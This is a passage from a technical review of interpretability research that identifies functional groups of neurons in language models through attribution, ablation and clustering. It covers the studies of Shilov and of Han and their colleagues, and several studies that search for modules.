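where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat y$ is the token the model considers most likely. The derivative measures how strongly $\hat y$'s log-probability responds to a small change in the activation. Multiplying it by the activation estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 has a score of 0.6. If the relation were exactly linear, ablating this neuron would reduce the probability of $\hat y$ to 55 per cent of its former value.

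This score groups neurons that contribute together, a stricter condition than being active together. A neuron scores zero if it is inactive or if it is active but has no influence on the next token. The two full-stop neurons in OpenAI's example co-activate perfectly, but the score connects them only if both affect the next token. Because the score is an absolute value, a neuron that suppresses $\hat y$ counts as much as one that promotes it, and a group can contain both kinds.

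For every prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, 150 in total. They left out the last two layers because contributions there were spread over more neurons, even on individual prompts.

### From lists to communities

Two neurons are linked if they appear together on at least five lists and their z-score is at least 8. The average neuron is on about 3,500 of the ten million lists, so two average neurons would share 1.2 lists by chance and must share 11 to be linked. If all neurons were independent and equally frequent, chance would link about 6,600 of the 92 billion possible pairs, far too few to form dense groups. But the threshold doesn't remove links between neurons that appear together only because they matter for the same type of text.

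Each list is limited to five neurons per layer, so it can include at most five of the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18. To find a group with more than five neurons in a layer, the algorithm has to combine prompts on which different members rank highest. This can work, since one of the communities it found for multiplication has 42 neurons in only four layers.

The researchers ran the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts Model at six resolutions ($\gamma$ = 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024) and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared on more than 20 per cent of the lists, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

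The researchers tested these communities for necessity and sufficiency, as described earlier, on another ten million prompts. Ablating the community, or its layers as a whole, has to change the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7, while ablating only its neighbours in those layers may change it by at most 0.2. When the researchers ablate the rest of a layer, they leave the always-on neurons in place. If the model was certain of a token before the ablation, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability falls to about 50 per cent, and a divergence of 0.2 means it falls to about 82 per cent.

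The researchers tested each community on every unbroken stretch of the list of layers in which it has neurons, and it could pass on any one of them. A community in 12 layers has 78 such stretches, so it has 78 chances to pass on each prompt. With thousands of communities tested, some will pass by luck, so the overall pass rate means little without a random baseline.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

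The community for "an" passed on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 per cent of which ended in the article "an". Shilov and colleagues then drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them, to find out how much of this behaviour it covers. They intervened on six of the community's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

Ablating the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. The probability of the model's original top token averaged 0.57 before ablation and changed by 0.42 on average. For example, the top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Ablating six random neurons changed most predictions very little, although random neurons are a weak control.

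The researchers kept the six neurons and four always-on ones and ablated the other 86,006 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was 0.053, and the top token's probability changed by 0.08 on average. When they kept just the four always-on neurons, the median divergence was 3.15, so those four can't account for the result. The six neurons are therefore necessary on most of these prompts and nearly sufficient within their layers.

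Oddly, removing the six neurons did more damage than removing almost everything in the six layers. This may be because the remaining neurons still promote words that fit the meaning, including "crucial", while the neurons that would have favoured a vowel are gone. On some prompts, removing the six made little difference. Many of these contained common expressions such as "to give you an example", which the model can presumably complete through another mechanism.

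To see how each neuron contributes, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts that the full community had passed. They kept the rest of the six layers ablated, except for the always-on neurons.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
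| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

No single neuron in the group is necessary. Even the layer 14 neuron, which produces most of the group's effect on its own, can be removed from the full group with hardly any effect. Ablating neurons one at a time, as Liu and colleagues did for rare tokens, would therefore have missed all six. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" because the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

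This can happen even if the neurons don't respond to each other's absence. Suppose the only choice is between words that start with a vowel and all other words, and the intact model gives vowel words a probability of 1. A divergence of 4.56 with all six neurons removed then means that vowel words have a probability of 1 per cent, or log-odds of about −4.6. The other values in the table imply that the neuron in layer 14 adds 4.6 points to the log-odds, the one in layer 5 adds 3.9, the one in layer 12 adds 2.2, and the remaining three add 2.5 together.

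The total is 13.1 points, almost three times what vowel words need to draw level. With any one neuron removed, vowel words still lead by about 4 points or more, and a 4-point lead corresponds to a probability of 98 per cent. The same contributions correctly predict that layers 5 and 14 alone will do almost as well as the full group. This estimate is crude because it treats averages over 100 prompts as if they came from one, but it suggests that the six neurons could simply be pushing in the same direction. Shilov and colleagues expect some of their communities to work this way and others to carry out successive steps of a computation. Comparing the output vectors of the six neurons would help show which description fits them.

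The six neurons could also have other functions. The 99.7 per cent figure covers only prompts on which the community passed all three tests, and a neuron may matter on other prompts in combination with different neurons, as in the invented four-neuron example. Ablating the six neurons on text without "an" would show whether they have other functions, but the paper does not report this test.

### A copying group that depends on one neuron

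Another community has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 and helps the model copy names from earlier in the text. In one prompt, a file called Delta.exe had already appeared, and the model predicted with certainty that "Delta" would come next. With the seven neurons ablated, it predicted "location" instead.

This group has far less redundancy than the one for "an", because the other six neurons can't replace one neuron in layer 23. Removing that neuron alone raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of a token, a divergence of 7.37 would mean that the token's probability fell below 0.1 per cent.

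A community can therefore pass the tests mainly because of one neuron, and a group can be necessary even if some of its members are not. The copying community has one indispensable neuron and the "an" community has none. Both meet the same definition of a functional subnetwork, so the difference shows up only when subsets of the neurons are tested. Attention heads that copy text may also work with these seven neurons, but Shilov and colleagues did not test this.

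### What the communities do

The table gives some of the other communities and the top prediction before and after ablation, with its probability.

| Function | Neurons | Layers | End of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | are (1.00) | is (0.65) |
| Plural "-s" | 9 | 7 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are (0.13) | leaders (0.53) |
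| Multiplication | 42 | 4 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (1.00) | 43 (0.51) |
| Addition | 8 | 2 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three (0.88) | four (0.65) |
| Ordinal endings | 21 | 9 | "Last updated date: 22" | nd (1.00) | th (0.99) |
| "Each other" | 6 | 5 | "come together to help" | each (0.81) | their (0.67) |
| Suppressing "fraction" | 2 | 1 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (0.21) | fractions (0.74) |

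Some of these functions are broader than their names suggest. The multiplication community also supports division and converting kilometres to miles. Others are very narrow, such as the "each other" community, which promotes "each" only where it begins that phrase, and the two neurons in the last row, which only keep the model from predicting one particular word too often.

Shilov and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model from OpenAI, to sort 5,281 communities into eight classes. These were all the communities found at $\gamma = 256$ that had passed on at least ten prompts. For each community, they gave the model up to 100 prompts, along with the predictions before and after ablation. The middle column gives each class's share of the prompts on which any of these communities passed.

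| Class | Share of prompts (%) | Share of communities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3 | 42.3 |
| Token suppression | 19.6 | 19.5 |
| Formatting | 19.4 | 9.3 |
| Grammar | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Topic | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Other | 2.5 | 5.3 |

More than 60 per cent of the communities handle set phrases or lower the probability of a particular word (token suppression). Few communities handle grammar, but they cover many prompts because "an" and plural nouns are common. Token suppression is concentrated in the last layers included in the search, retrieval and computation around layers 17 to 22, and the completion of split words in the first layer.

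The researchers acknowledge that the labels may be wrong or too broad, and a classifier that must choose one main label will tend to hide a second function. If the overview is roughly right, though, most of these groups are much narrower than "the part of the model that does mathematics". The researchers suggest that training may reserve small groups of neurons for frequent computations that need a precise answer, because this would protect those computations from interference. They did not test this idea, and a search of this kind finds frequent behaviours more easily whether or not the idea is right.

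### Coverage and the random baseline

At least one community passed on 10.3 per cent of the new prompts. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", though a community need only account for the contribution of one of the model's 32 MLP layers. The figure falls to 8.7 per cent if one community must pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3 per cent if it must pass in at least twelve. With communities of no more than 16 neurons, the single-layer figure is 6.7 per cent.

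The communities also generalise to new text. Coverage on new prompts was almost the same as the 10.2 per cent on the prompts used to find them.

The researchers compare their 10.3 per cent with a random baseline of 3 per cent, which they say used the same setup. The baseline actually comes from a smaller, separate experiment in the paper's appendix, in which they built communities from one million prompts and tested them on 852,263. The first 10,000 communities, ranked by how many additional prompts each explained, covered 9.94 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, coverage fell to 2.91 per cent. The proper comparison is therefore 9.94 with 2.91, a ratio of 3.4. The paper has no shuffled baseline for the ten-million-prompt search, or for the figures that require four or twelve layers.

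The 2.91 per cent baseline probably reflects more than chance. Shuffling changes which neurons are grouped together but not the neurons themselves, so if one neuron carries nearly all of a function within its layer, its group can pass whatever the other members are. Subtracting the baseline therefore removes some real single-neuron effects along with chance, which makes it a good control for whether the choice of partners matters. That choice apparently matters for roughly 7 per cent of prompts in the smaller experiment.

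### Contributing together compared with being active together

In the same experiment, Shilov and colleagues repeated the procedure with several alternatives to the attribution score, still taking five neurons per layer. Some alternatives used only activations, so they grouped neurons that were strongly active on the same prompts.

| Score used to choose the neurons | Prompts explained (%) |
|---|---|
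| Activation × gradient for the top prediction | 9.94 |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04 |
| Activation × gradient for the actual next token | 8.88 |
| Activation × gradient for the lead over the second-best token | 8.74 |
| Gradient only | 6.31 |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91 |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 2.74 |
| Activation only | 2.72 |
| Standardised activation only | 2.53 |

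Groups based on activity alone did slightly worse than the shuffled communities, though not necessarily worse than random groups of neurons, since the shuffled communities consisted of neurons that attribution had already selected as influential. Still, the difference between 2.7 and 9.9 per cent is the clearest evidence so far that strong joint activity is a poor guide to which neurons jointly determine a prediction.

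The comparison has two limits. The five most active neurons in a layer are a small and unusual selection, and measuring co-activation among all 14,336 might reveal better groups. The causal tests also measure effects only on the next token, which favours scores based on that token's gradient. A co-active group that prepares information for a later token would fail these tests even if it had a clear function.

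### What the search cannot detect

Shilov and colleagues scored and ablated neurons only at the last token of the prompt. For "2+5=", this includes neurons that add at the equals sign but not those that register the numbers at earlier tokens. In Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit, it would also miss the neurons that represent singular or plural at the noun, several tokens before the verb.

Leaving out layers 30 and 31 also limits the results. Token suppression becomes more common towards the end of the network, and the neurons that regulate confidence in GPT-2 and Pythia are in the last layer. The excluded layers may well contain more groups of this type, or they may work in a way that doesn't divide into small groups.

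The search also provides no evidence on whether some neurons tend to be inactive when others are active, because it links two neurons only if their z-score is at least 8. The data are poorly suited to testing this anyway. Two average neurons would share only 1.2 lists by chance, so a pair that never shared one would have a z-score of about −1. Such a pair would reach −8 only if each neuron were on about 25,000 lists, seven times the average. Neurons in the same layer would also appear together less often because each list has room for only five of them. The communities therefore support the idea that some neurons work together, but not that they stay inactive when other groups are active.

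### The other 90 per cent of prompts

On about 90 per cent of the new prompts, no community passed the tests. Overlapping groups could explain part of this, but overlap alone would not make a community fail. In the four-neuron example, A and B are necessary and sufficient whenever AB is active, so the pair would pass if the search returned it as a candidate.

The search would never propose the pair, because Leiden either keeps the four neurons together or separates all of them. If it separated them, A without B would fail the sufficiency test. If it kept them together, the group of four would pass on all six features despite having no single function. In a real model, such a merged group could also exceed the 128-neuron limit and be excluded. Overlap can therefore cause the method to miss some groups and pass others that aren't functional units.

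The results at different resolutions fit this explanation but don't prove it. The best single resolution explained 5.7 per cent of prompts and all six together explained 10.3 per cent, so nearly half of the explained prompts needed more than one partition. That would happen if groups overlapped, but also if they only differed in size. Eight further resolutions added less than 0.1 percentage points, so more partitions of the same kind will evidently not close the gap, but an algorithm that allows overlap might.

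More text is also unlikely to raise coverage much. Coverage was 9.94 per cent with one million prompts and 10.3 per cent with ten million, although the test prompts differed somewhat. More text may still help with rare behaviours, and Shilov and colleagues found that the choice of text affects which communities they discover.

Redundancy is a more serious obstacle. If the model can complete an expression in several ways, no small group of neurons is necessary for it, so the prompt can't pass. Redundancy could also make the strongest groups the hardest to detect. When a group supplies far more than a prediction needs, a small change in any one member has almost no effect, which lowers that neuron's attribution score, and neurons that decide less important details may replace it in the top five.

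Finally, some predictions may really depend on more neurons than the limit of 128. The agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues needed about 200, although that count included some neurons more than once. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can lie in perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, so a prediction can be spread over many neurons without superposition.

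The low coverage is also compatible with Nick Cammarata's estimate, which thezvi quotes, that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job. Coverage depends on whether a small, recurring group of neurons determines the next token, and a prediction can instead combine hundreds of neurons that each have a clear meaning.

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing each unexplained prompt individually. They could keep the prompt's own 128 highest-scoring neurons in a set of layers and ablate the others. If the prediction survived and depended on those neurons, the search missed a small group for that prompt. Researchers could then check whether the same neurons also appear in small groups for unrelated prompts, as overlapping codes would require. If the prediction did not survive, either the computation is more widely distributed or the attribution score chose the wrong neurons.

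## Language, reasoning and other task domains: groups spanning whole models

Most of the communities that Shilov and colleagues found have one narrow behaviour, such as choosing the word after "an". Neuroscientists usually divide the human brain much more coarsely, with one network of regions for language, another for mathematics and logic, and others for reasoning about people and about physical objects. Several teams have looked for equally broad groups in language models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed test, found that tasks which depend on the same brain network in humans share far more neurons in language models than tasks which depend on different networks.

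### Language-selective units

Neuroscientists find a person's language network with a "localizer", which compares the brain's response to sentences with its response to a control, such as lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). According to Han and colleagues, the study identified language-selective units and showed that these units have a causal role in language tasks, but extending the approach to reasoning gave mixed results.

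A localizer selects units by how strongly they respond. This may explain some of the mixed results, because the activity-based groups in Shilov and colleagues' comparison were a poor guide to what determines a prediction. In a second study, from 2026, AlKhamissi and colleagues found sets of units that respond to different forms of reasoning, but did not test whether the sets overlap or what the units do.

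### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks. Eight concern language, including subject-verb agreement and plurals of invented words. Twenty concern formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code). Nine concern physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine concern social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The researchers ran the tasks on six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

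Each task consists of minal pairs, each made up of two similar inputs with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", or "the key" and "the keys" before a verb. A task counted only if the model answered both inputs correctly in at least 60 per cent of the task's pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25 per cent of pairs.

The researchers scored neurons by attribution, much as Arora and colleagues did for agreement. For each pair of inputs, they multiplied the difference between a neuron's activations by the gradient of the original answer's lead over the alternative. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two inputs and it also affects the choice of answer. The researchers added up each neuron's scores over all of a task's pairs and kept the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest positive totals, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and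 2,523 in the largest.

They computed the scores only at the last token of the prompt, so they missed the neurons that respond to a plural noun several words earlier. Shilov and colleagues' search missed these neurons too.

### Overlap within and between domains

The overlap between two tasks is the Jaccard similarity of their neuron sets, or the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. The difference was significant in all six models.

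An overlap of 12.9 per cent is lower than it may sound. If two sets of equal size have a Jaccard similarity of $J$, the share of each set that also belongs to the other is

$$\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

The average overlap between two tasks' top neurons is 23 per cent within a domain and 6 per cent between domains. At 23 per cent, about 300 of the 1,311 neurons for one task would also be in the set for another task in the same domain. Two random sets of this size would share one or two neurons, so both kinds of overlap are far above chance. But two tasks in the same domain typically have mostly different top neurons, and the average doesn't show whether any neurons belong to all the tasks in a domain.

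Some of the low overlap must come from noise, because neurons near the cutoff can easily fall on either side of it. One could estimate the noise by splitting a task's examples into two halves and comparing the resulting sets of neurons. The rest presumably reflects real differences between tasks. For example, agreement in number and in gender are both grammar, but they require different information.

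The averages also depend on how many tasks each domain has. Formal reasoning supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs, and it has the highest overlap and the largest ablation effect:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy lost, same domain (points) | Accuracy lost, other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
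| Language | 8 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

If each domain counted equally, the average overlap within a domain would be 11.4 per cent. The pattern would still hold, but the overlap within social reasoning in particular is lower than the headline figure.

The separation is also limited to the most influential neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5 per cent instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the Jaccard similarity was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them. This means that two tasks from the same domain shared about 25 per cent of their selected neurons, and two tasks from different domains shared about 19 per cent. The researchers note that large sets drawn from a limited pool must overlap more, but chance would produce a Jaccard similarity of only 2.6 per cent.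 Chance therefore doesn't explain most of the overlap between domains, and a model can't be divided into four separate parts.

### Ablating one task's neurons during another task

The last two columns of the table come from an experiment in which Han and colleagues disrupted the top neurons for one task while the model performed another, covering all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. Weighting each domain equally reduces the average same-domain drop to 19.1 points.

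For social reasoning, the effect was not statistically significant. Disrupting neurons from other social tasks lowered performance on a social task by 7.9 points, while disrupting neurons from the other three domains lowered it by 3.7 points.

The intervention was harsher than an ordinary ablation. The researchers gave the selected neurons the activations they would have had on the alternative input, whose correct answer is different, so these neurons now supplied evidence for the wrong answer. Mean and zero ablation only remove evidence. In Qwen2.5-32B, the one model on which the researchers compared the methods, they did much less damage:

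| Domain | Alternative activations (points lost) | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Mean ablation, effect on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The neurons are still selective under mean ablation, which does 3 to 13 times as much damage inside the domain as outside it. But accuracy on physical reasoning falls by less than 2 points, so the model depends little on the top neurons from another physical task. These neurons can push it towards a wrong answer, but it usually answers correctly without them. Redundancy of the kind found in the "an" community could explain this.

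Han and colleagues did not test sufficiency, so by the strict definition these sets do not yet qualify as functional subnetworks. There is also no direct evidence that the neurons in a set are active together, because the scores are totals over many examples. Different neurons could matter for different examples and still end up in the same set.

In one free-writing example, the researchers zero-ablated the top 5 per cent of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons for one domain and asked the model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. Without the language neurons, the model's physics stayed correct but its grammar broke down. Without the physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. The example covers only one question and uses the threshold at which the domains' neuron groups overlap most.

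### Clustering the tasks without labels

The researchers also checked whether the four domains emerge from the overlaps alone. They linked each task to the five tasks with which it shared the most neurons, applied hierarchical clustering and cut the result into four groups. To compare these groups with the domains, they used the adjusted Rand index,

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}{\max(\text{RI}) - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}$$

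where RI is the share of task pairs that both divisions treat alike, either by putting the two tasks together or by keeping them apart. The index is 1 for identical divisions and averages 0 for random ones. The result was 0.78. For scale, moving three of the twenty formal tasks into the physical group would give 0.81, and moving four would give 0.75.

This is strong agreement for a method that had no access to the labels. However, Han and colleagues chose the number of groups in advance, so the result shows that the best division into four resembles the four domains, but it can't show that four is the natural number of groups. Arithmetic, logic and code might separate just as cleanly in a division into six.

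### Vocabulary, prompt format and minimal pairs

Tasks in one domain also resemble each other on the surface. The physical tasks mention charcoal and rubber ducks, and the social tasks mention people and feelings. A search based on activity alone would put neurons that respond to these words into the domain groups, even if those neurons played no part in reasoning.

Minimal pairs remove much of this problem. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on every prompt that begins "What is the physical outcome", its activation is the same for both members of a pair, so the difference and the score are both 0. Any part of an activation that depends only on wording or format the two inputs share cancels in the same way.

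The differences between the inputs remain, and in some tasks they are large. Seven of the nine physical tasks change the whole scenario, for example from a torch pointed at charcoal to one pointed at a steel knife. All seven also use the same template, which shows two solved examples and then asks for a third case to be labelled. Any neurons that help the model choose between two labels it has just seen could score high in all seven tasks, whatever the labels mean. Three of the nine social tasks have a similar template. If format matters, judging whether an act is moral should share more neurons with judging whether an object floats than other social tasks do. The physical tasks do have the highest overlap with other domains, as one would expect if format matters, but there could be other reasons.

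Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, so the neurons they share may represent grammatical number rather than language in general.

To examine the role of shared meaning, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of their neurons. The best of four similarity measures, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the score from clustering by neurons. Counting shared words gave 0.12. The researchers then used regression to test whether belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap among tasks with equally similar prompts. It did for all four measures, with a coefficient of 0.38 to 0.47 for three of them but only 0.14 for the sentence model. Domain therefore predicts overlap beyond what shared meaning explains, but the estimated size of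 its effect depends on how well meaning is measured.

The researchers also ran all 46 tasks through GPT-2 Small, which can handle the language tasks but not the others. It answered both versions correctly in 77 per cent of the language pairs. In the other domains it did so in only 3 to 9 per cent of pairs, because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its overlaps showed little structure once the language tasks were left out. Since GPT-2 can represent words for people and objects, this is evidence that vocabulary isn't the whole explanation.

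It is weaker evidence against format as the main cause. A model that gives the same answer to both inputs is neither using the template nor reasoning, so it would lack neurons for either purpose. The top 0.1 per cent of GPT-2 Small is also only 37 neurons, so its overlaps are noisy. A better control would keep the large models and vary the format, for instance by asking about buoyancy once with the template and once as a plain question. If the two versions shared more neurons than two unrelated tasks with the same template, format could not be the main cause.

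### Domain-selective neurons can still be polysemantic

A neuron that belongs to only one domain can still respond to unrelated things. For example, a neuron might contribute to sums ending in 7, to the third item of a Python list, and to the word "all" in a syllogism. Han and colleagues would count this neuron as selective for formal reasoning, because their measure tests whether a neuron's important roles cross domains, not how many roles it has.

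The 46 tasks also cover only a tiny part of what these models do. A neuron that ranks in the top 0.1 per cent only for arithmetic may still be active on German words or chemical names in ordinary text. It may also contribute to tasks in other domains, but rank below the cutoff for them.

Selectivity places some limit on polysemanticity. If a neuron had three important features drawn at random from four equally large domains, the chance that all three came from the same domain would be only 1 in 16. If far more than 1 in 16 neurons were selective for one domain, that would mean training tends to combine features from the same domain.

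Similar tasks can share neurons because they share features. Addition in digits and addition in words both need the sum, so a neuron that represents the sum will appear in both sets without being polysemantic. The overlap between similar tasks therefore need not conflict with the toy models of superposition, in which features share dimensions most easily if they rarely occur together. Those models suggest that a neuron is more likely to combine a feature of grammar with one of chemistry than to combine two features of arithmetic. Overlap alone doesn't show whether a shared neuron represents one feature or two, so researchers would have to examine what it responds to in each task.

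### Three searches without fixed domains

Han and colleagues started with four domains and tested whether neurons respect them. Other researchers have let an algorithm find the groups. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided all of a model's neurons into modules. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped whole weight matrices. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, who are not the team that studied rare tokens, adapted a method from brain imaging. All three describe their groups as functional, but they differ in what they group and in whether they intervene:

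| Study | What it groups | Objective | Size of the groups | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | MLP neurons | High activity on matching texts, in groups of similar size | About 12,500 to 106,000 neurons | None |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices | Dense links between matrices that serve the same skills | Subsets of 224 matrices | Fine-tuning |
| Liu, Gao and colleagues | Entries of the MLP output | Statistically independent components | 15 to 72 entries in one GPT-2 test | Switching groups off, or keeping only them |

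### Dividing every neuron among modules

Yu and colleagues ran 7,000 texts from seven categories, such as coding, translation and ethics, through three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each text, they averaged the absolute activation of every neuron over all tokens. They then rescaled each neuron's values so that 0 is its average over the texts and 1 is one standard deviation above it. An algorithm sorted the neurons and the texts into $K$ matching groups $(U_k, S_k)$, with every neuron and every text in exactly one group. It moved one neuron or text at a time to whichever group most increased the product $\xi \cdot B$, where

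$$\xi = \frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

The first factor is the average activity of neurons on their own group's texts. The second rewards groups of equal size, because without it one huge group and several tiny ones could score well.

In the 7-billion-parameter model with ten groups, $\xi$ was 0.70, so neurons were on average 0.7 standard deviations more active than usual on their own group's texts. $B$ was 97 per cent of its highest possible value, which means each group contained roughly a tenth of the neurons, about 53,000. The objective imposes these sizes, so even if only a few hundred neurons specialised in mathematics, the algorithm would still have to put them in a group of tens of thousands.

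Yu and colleagues tested whether the groups are informative by reducing each text to ten numbers, the average activity of each group, and training a simple classifier to identify the text's category from them. The classifier was right for 75 per cent of new texts, compared with 14 per cent by chance and 73 per cent for the best of five standard clustering methods. This shows that average activity differs between types of text, but it would differ even if the neurons responded only to vocabulary. Repeating the test with randomly divided neurons would show how much the grouping itself contributes.

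The labels suggest that vocabulary and format do play a part. The researchers produced them by giving a language model the texts that most activated each group and asking what the texts had in common. With five groups, the labels included short direct queries, non-English text, and prompts that assign the model a persona. These describe how people write prompts and are hard to see as separate abilities. With more groups, a broad writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing. The researchers call this a function hierarchy, but any method that divides the same texts more finely will tend to produce narrower topics.

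They found co-activation on a very large scale, averaged over whole texts. They did not ablate any of the modules, so it remains unknown whether the "mathematics" module is needed for mathematics.

### Communities of weight matrices

Bhandari and colleagues use "module" to mean one of the seven large weight matrices in each layer, four in attention and three in the MLP. Each of the three models they studied, all versions of Llama with about 7 billion parameters, has 224 such matrices. Each MLP matrix covers all 11,008 neurons in its layer, so this approach can't detect groups of neurons within a layer.

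The researchers drew up a list of 53 cognitive skills in four categories (memory, executive function, language and social cognition) and asked ChatGPT to mark which skills each question in 174 datasets requires. They then pruned the model separately for each dataset, removing the weights that mattered least for it. If $B^{SD}_{ij}$ counts how often dataset $j$ requires skill $i$, and $B^{DM}_{jk}$ measures how important matrix $k$ is for that dataset, then

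$$B^{SM}_{ik} = \sum_j B^{SD}_{ij}\,B^{DM}_{jk}, \qquad P_{kl} = \sum_i B^{SM}_{ik}\,B^{SM}_{il}$$

The first quantity connects matrices to skills, and the second connects two matrices that serve the same skills. The researchers ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times on the resulting graph and combined the results into communities. They built a similar graph for the skills.

The communities of matrices had statistically different skill profiles, but the communities of skills did not match the four cognitive categories. The adjusted Rand index was between −0.05 and 0.08, about what random groups would give.

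Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned only the matrices in one community, on datasets that suited its skills. This worked no better than fine-tuning a random selection of the same size, although it changed the weights more. Fine-tuning all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. They conclude that models store skills in a distributed way.

The random selection was a demanding control because it replaced each matrix with one of the same type from a layer or two away. Neighbouring layers often have similar functions, so a broadly localised skill could produce the same result. Fine-tuning also tests where a model can learn something new, which may differ from where it already performs the task.

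The index near 0 here does not necessarily contradict the 0.78 in Han and colleagues' study, which found that the top neurons for the four domains are mostly different but lie largely in the same middle and late layers. A study of whole matrices would average over all these neurons and show little separation. The skill labels may add to the difference, since they include iconic and echoic memory, the brief storage of sights and sounds, which a written multiple-choice question can hardly test.

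### Component analysis borrowed from brain imaging

A brain scanner records thousands of small regions at once, and each recording mixes the activity of several networks. Neuroscientists separate them with independent component analysis. Liu, Gao and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B by writing the model's values on token $t$ as

$$x(t) \approx \sum_{k} s_k(t)\,a_k$$

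Each pattern $a_k$ gives every unit a weight, and $s_k(t)$ is the strength of that pattern on the token. The formula resembles the factorisation that Shafran and colleagues used, but here the algorithm chooses patterns whose strengths are as statistically independent as possible. The units with the largest weights in a pattern form a "functional network". A unit can belong to several networks, an overlap that Yu and colleagues exclude.

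The units are entries of the MLP output rather than neurons, and GPT-2 Small has 9,216 of them. Each entry mixes the activations of many neurons. Arora and colleagues found much larger circuits when they used these entries instead of neurons.

Liu, Gao and colleagues extracted ten template networks from 100 texts and looked for similar ones in other texts. They counted two networks as similar if their Jaccard similarity was above 0.2. They found many matches in GPT-2 but only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B, across 400 texts of four types with ten networks each. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely and need more components, but the results could equally mean that the networks are unstable.

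Switching networks off gave clearer results. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to classify news articles, switching off one network of 36 entries lowered accuracy from 86 to 57 per cent, and switching off another of 15 entries lowered it to 68 per cent. Six of the ten networks had little effect when switched off individually. Switching off all ten together lowered accuracy to 56 per cent. Switching off several times as many entries, a random 15 per cent of the total, lowered it only to 85 per cent.

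The random entries are a weak control. Entries whose values vary widely tend to have large weights in the patterns, so the method is more likely to select them whether or not they work together. A fair comparison would remove other entries with equally variable values.

The researchers also tested whether the networks were sufficient by keeping only them. With ten networks, or 86 entries, the news classifier reached 68 per cent. It needed 128 networks (830 entries) to reach 85 per cent and 512 networks (1,606 entries) to match the original. Those 1,606 entries are over a sixth of the MLP output, which is a small part of the model but too large to be a specific group.

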